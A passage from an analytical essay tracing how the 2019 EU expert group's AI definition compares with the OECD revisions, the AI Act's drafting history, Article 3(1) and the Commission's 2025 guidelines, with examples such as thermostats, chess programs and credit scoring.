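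The revision moved towards the 2019 EU wording in two ways. First, it added adaptation, which the EU group had included from the start in the narrower sense of a system learning from the effects of its own actions. Second, the word "infers" restored a step between input and output, which the EU group described as interpreting and reasoning and which the OECD's short 2019 definition had left out. This step may exclude the thermostat, which applies a rule without working anything out. The exclusion is less certain because the memorandum counts decision trees as AI models, and a thermostat's rule is a decision tree with a single fork.

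The OECD moved away from the EU group's assumption that a person supplies the goals. It also did not adopt the "best action". Overall, the new definition overlaps more with the EU text, but there is no sign that the OECD took its wording from there.

The OECD did take account of the EU in 2023, and this time there is a record of it. Sun and colleagues quote the memorandum's aim to "support broad alignment" with definitions then under discussion in the EU. Those discussions concerned the AI Act, not the expert group's paper, and the Act adopted much of the OECD's new wording. The link to the textbook also continued, as Russell wrote an article for the OECD explaining the revision.

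### Floridi's consensus between Brussels and Washington

Floridi, a former member of the EU expert group, regretted the loss of "human-defined". In December 2023 he argued that the EU and the United States had come close to agreeing on a legal definition of AI. He pointed to the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which appears in both the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The executive order took its definition from a 2020 US law, which had copied the OECD's longer text almost word for word.

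For Floridi, the phrase expresses the core of the agreement, which is that people design and use AI for their own ends and so deserve the praise or blame for what it does. He calls the OECD's decision to drop it a mistake that encourages science fiction about machines with minds and selfish objectives. He also considers "explicit or implicit" a distinction that makes no difference. But he welcomes the addition of "content", which the executive order lacks. He says that the order, read strictly, leaves out much of generative AI.

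Floridi is right that "explicit or implicit" excludes nothing, since every objective is one or the other. His worry about responsibility is less convincing, because the OECD did not say that machines choose their own goals, and it deliberately left liability to national law in its memorandum. The old wording was also risky, because a company whose system had learned a harmful objective in training could have argued that no human had defined that objective, and that the system was therefore not AI.

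## How much of it reached the EU AI Act?

Very little of the 2019 wording reached the AI Act. The Commission quoted the expert group's definition in full in 2020, but based its 2021 proposal for the Act on the OECD's definition. The final Article 3(1) is nearly identical to the OECD's 2023 revision. A few of the group's ideas are still recognisable, such as treating adaptation as optional and including both rules and learned models.

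### The White Paper of 2020

The European Commission first set out plans for an AI law in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document published in February 2020. The Commission wanted a clear definition because the law would apply to products and services that rely on AI. The definition had to be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress and precise enough to provide legal certainty, both of which are among Schuett's six requirements. The White Paper notes that the Commission gave a first definition in April 2018 and that the expert group "further refined" it. A footnote quotes the group's final text of April 2019 in full.

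The main text, however, describes AI much more simply, with "data" and "algorithms" as its main elements. Much as in the expert group's account, AI products perceive their environment, and people determine the goals for which a system optimises. But the Commission also wrote that these products can act "without following a pre-determined set of instructions", which fits a learned model better than the symbolic rules that the group had included.

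More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021). At least 11% of large companies and 10% of small and medium-sized ones considered its description of AI in terms of data and algorithms too broad, while 2% of large companies and none of the smaller ones considered it too narrow. Civil society organisations tended to find it too narrow, which is surprising because nearly all software consists of algorithms that process data.

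### Why the Commission chose the OECD's definition

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In the impact assessment of the same date, officials called the precise definition of AI "highly contested" and explained why they were building on the OECD's definition. They considered it neutral between technologies, whereas a definition limited to machine learning, for example, could distort competition and soon become outdated. They also thought it was broad enough to cover all the problematic uses they had identified and would make the EU's rules compatible with those of its main trading partners.

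The expert group's definition is also flexible and covers more than one technique. But it offered less common ground with trading partners, because it came from the Commission's own advisers, while 42 countries had endorsed the OECD's definition.

The group had more influence on the substance of the law. The European Commission derived its five requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and good data, from the group's ethics guidelines. Officials also referred readers to a Joint Research Centre report that reviewed existing definitions and took the group's definition as its starting point.

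In 2020, the European Parliament had asked for the law to cover robotics and "related technologies" as well, including any technology that can detect "biometric, genetic or other data". The Commission refused, because anything that processes "other data" would then count as AI.

### The 2021 proposal and its list of techniques

The proposal defines an AI system as software developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. The software generates content, predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs for objectives defined by people, and these outputs influence the environments it interacts with.

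Most of the definition in the Commission's proposal comes from the OECD's 2019 text. The Commission added "content" to cover deepfakes, more than two years before the OECD did the same. Two details are closer to the expert group's definition. According to the impact assessment, the law would define AI as a "machine-based system", but the proposal uses "software", the word that begins the group's definition. The clearest trace of the group's wording is in recital 6 of the preamble, where the environment can be "in a physical or digital dimension", which matches the group's definition and not the OECD's.

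Annex I, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, has three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including knowledge bases, symbolic reasoning and expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which updates probabilities as new data arrive), and search and optimisation methods.

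All of this except the statistical methods was already in the expert group's list of disciplines, which put search and optimisation under machine reasoning. Robotics is missing, although according to the impact assessment the list was going to include "cognitive robotics".

The bigger change was that the list now determined which software the law covered. Linear regression, Dahlke's example of how broad a technical definition can be, is a statistical approach, so a shop that used it to forecast next month's sales would have had an AI system under the law, though not necessarily one with any legal obligations.

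The European Commission called the definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". It added a list of techniques in an annex for legal certainty, and would be able to update the list as technology changed. In effect, it tried to make the article flexible and the annex precise, in line with the White Paper. But software had to use a listed technique to count as AI, so the definition as a whole was only as technology neutral as the list.

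### Broad or narrow?

Critics soon objected to the list. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the definition was so broad that it would regulate many kinds of software. They warned of significant costs for companies in sectors the law treats as high-risk. For example, an employer that ranked job applicants with a simple statistical formula could face the same rules as one that used a neural network.

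A narrow definition also fits the reasons for having an AI law. In October 2020 EU governments called for action on the opacity, complexity, bias, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour of certain AI systems. A short program with rules that anyone can read has few of these features, and existing law on discrimination and consumer protection already applies to it. Some of the proposed requirements would also make little sense for such a program, such as checking the quality of training data it does not have.

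One argument for a broad definition is that software can harm people whichever technique it uses. COHUBICOL makes this point about "less fancy" software, since someone who wrongly loses a benefit is no better off if the program followed hand-written rules. The European Commission noted in 2021 that most AI systems then in use were rule-based, and that many combined rules with learning. A definition limited to machine learning would have missed most of them and given companies a reason to use an older technique, or to claim they did. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported concerns that the draft was too broad and that it might leave loopholes for companies seeking to evade regulation.

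Supporters of a broad definition can answer the argument about costs by pointing out that the Act's obligations depend mainly on risk. Calling a sales forecast AI costs a shop little if no duties follow. The employer with the simple formula would still face the costs, because recruitment is a high-risk use. But mistakes in recruitment also do serious harm, so the case for including simple software is strongest there. Lawmakers could have kept the broad definition and adjusted the requirements for systems without training data, but they narrowed the definition instead.

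### The Council and the Parliament

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the national governments. Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's meetings, collected written comments from 18 governments. In November 2021 it presented a new text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). This text replaced the Commission's definition with one in three steps: an AI system receives data and inputs from machines or people, "infers" how to achieve human-defined objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling", and generates outputs. The techniques in Annex I still applied.

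Slovenia wanted to exclude traditional software that people do not normally consider AI. Its text happened to be closer to the expert group's definition than the Commission's was, because it restored the step between taking in data and producing a result. It also used the verb "infers" two years before the OECD's revised definition did, although the longer definition by the OECD's expert group had already included "model inference" in 2019.

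A year later, the governments settled their position in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which required an AI system to use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council deleted Annex I and the Commission's power to amend it, and moved the explanation of the two approaches to the recitals. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a system also had to operate with "elements of autonomy", and the Council's definition was "slightly narrower" than the Commission's. BusinessEurope (2022), an employers' federation, praised the Council's decisions on the definition but remained troubled by the law's overall direction.

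The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that the Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its definition had no list of techniques and did not mention inference. The law firm bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence* describes the definition as aligned with the OECD's. The two definitions share "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy", but the Parliament replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", which the OECD approved only in November 2023.

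### Article 3(1) beside the 2019 definition

Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a deal in December 2023, a month after the OECD's revision. The final definition combines the Council's term "infers" with the Parliament's references to machine-based systems and explicit or implicit objectives. The table compares it with the expert group's text.

| Element | AI HLEG, April 2019 | Article 3(1) | Outcome |
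|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "software (and possibly also hardware) systems" | "machine-based system" | reworded |
| Designed by humans | "designed by humans" | no wording | dropped |
| Complex goal | "given a complex goal" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | reworded, without "complex" |
| Perceiving | "perceiving their environment through data acquisition" | "from the input it receives" | reworded |
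| Reasoning | "reasoning on the knowledge, or processing the information" | "infers" | reworded |
| Best action | "deciding the best action(s) to take" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "best" dropped; decisions are one output of several |
| Place of effects | "physical or digital dimension" | "physical or virtual environments" | reworded |
| Method | "symbolic rules or learn a numeric model" | no wording | dropped, but recital 12 has a similar pair |
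| Adapting | "can also adapt their behaviour" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | kept as an option, reworded |
| Autonomy | no wording | "varying levels of autonomy" | added |

"Reworded" here means that the content is similar. It does not imply that lawmakers edited the 2019 text, since nearly all of the wording in the third column also appears in the OECD's revision.

Recital 12, which explains Article 3(1), distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Techniques that allow a system to infer include machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which correspond roughly to the expert group's learned models and symbolic rules. The 2019 definition described AI systems as designed by humans, whereas under recital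 12 a system may fall outside the Act because humans alone wrote its rules.

The change affects the four systems used earlier to test the 2019 definition. The language-model agent is still clearly AI. The image classifier now is too, because it has learned a model and its labels are predictions. The thermostat is not AI, since it only executes a rule that somebody wrote. The benefits program is probably not AI for the same reason. It could count as AI if its programmers put the benefits rules into an expert system that draws its own conclusions from them, instead of writing them as ordinary code, even though the family would receive the same payment.

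Article 3(1) has applied since 2 February 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify and delay parts of the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but it did not propose changing this definition.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Act requires the Commission to explain how to apply the definition. The Commission's guidelines were public by 11 February 2025, when a blog posted them as *Text of EU Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence* (2025). The formally adopted version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025.

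The Commission divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and influence on an environment. Most exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers quantum computers and biological systems that can compute. Adaptiveness is optional. Autonomy rules out only systems that people operate entirely by hand, so a program that needs someone to type in data still counts as autonomous if it produces the output itself.

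The Act relies on inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition", to separate AI from other software. The 2019 definition relied on the words "complex goal" instead. Inference is easier to check because it partly concerns how developers built the system. The Commission interprets inference to include the building phase, when a system derives a model from data or developers encode experts' knowledge. A neural network that no longer learns therefore still counts as AI.

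The guidelines then describe four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- Systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods. One example uses machine learning to approximate cloud and turbulence processes in weather forecasting, and another allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as database searches, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards.
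- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions. The example is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm, which chooses a move on the assumption that the opponent will reply with the best one.
- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

### Chess programs and credit scores

The chess program example directly conflicts with the 2019 account of AI. The expert group counted search and optimisation as AI and accepted that AI systems achieve only bounded rationality. The European Commission describes heuristics in similar terms, as techniques for cases where an exact solution is impractical "due to time or resource constraints", but does not count them as AI.

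The exclusion of the chess program is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, where the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI. The Commission points out that the program can assess positions without learning from data, but the early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which it counts as AI, did not learn from data either. A few pages later it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the ones it counts as AI.

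This hardly matters for chess, since Schuett uses game-playing programs as an example of AI that needs no regulation. The exclusions for optimisation and simple prediction have a weaker basis. Some of those systems use machine learning, which recital 12 names as a technique that enables inference. The Commission excludes simple prediction systems because of their performance, although Article 3(1) sets no minimum performance. It also suggests that long-established use may indicate that a system is only basic data processing. McCarthy complained that people stop calling something AI once it works, and the Commission's suggestion makes that habit a legal test.

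The definition of AI matters for credit scoring because the Act classes the scoring of individuals as high-risk, and banks have long used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome such as default. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods", and they name linear and logistic regression as examples. This could mean that a score calculated by logistic regression is not AI, or that only tools for speeding up such calculations are excluded. The second interpretation fits the Commission's examples better. A bank that relied on the first would be taking a risk, because the guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice could reject that interpretation.
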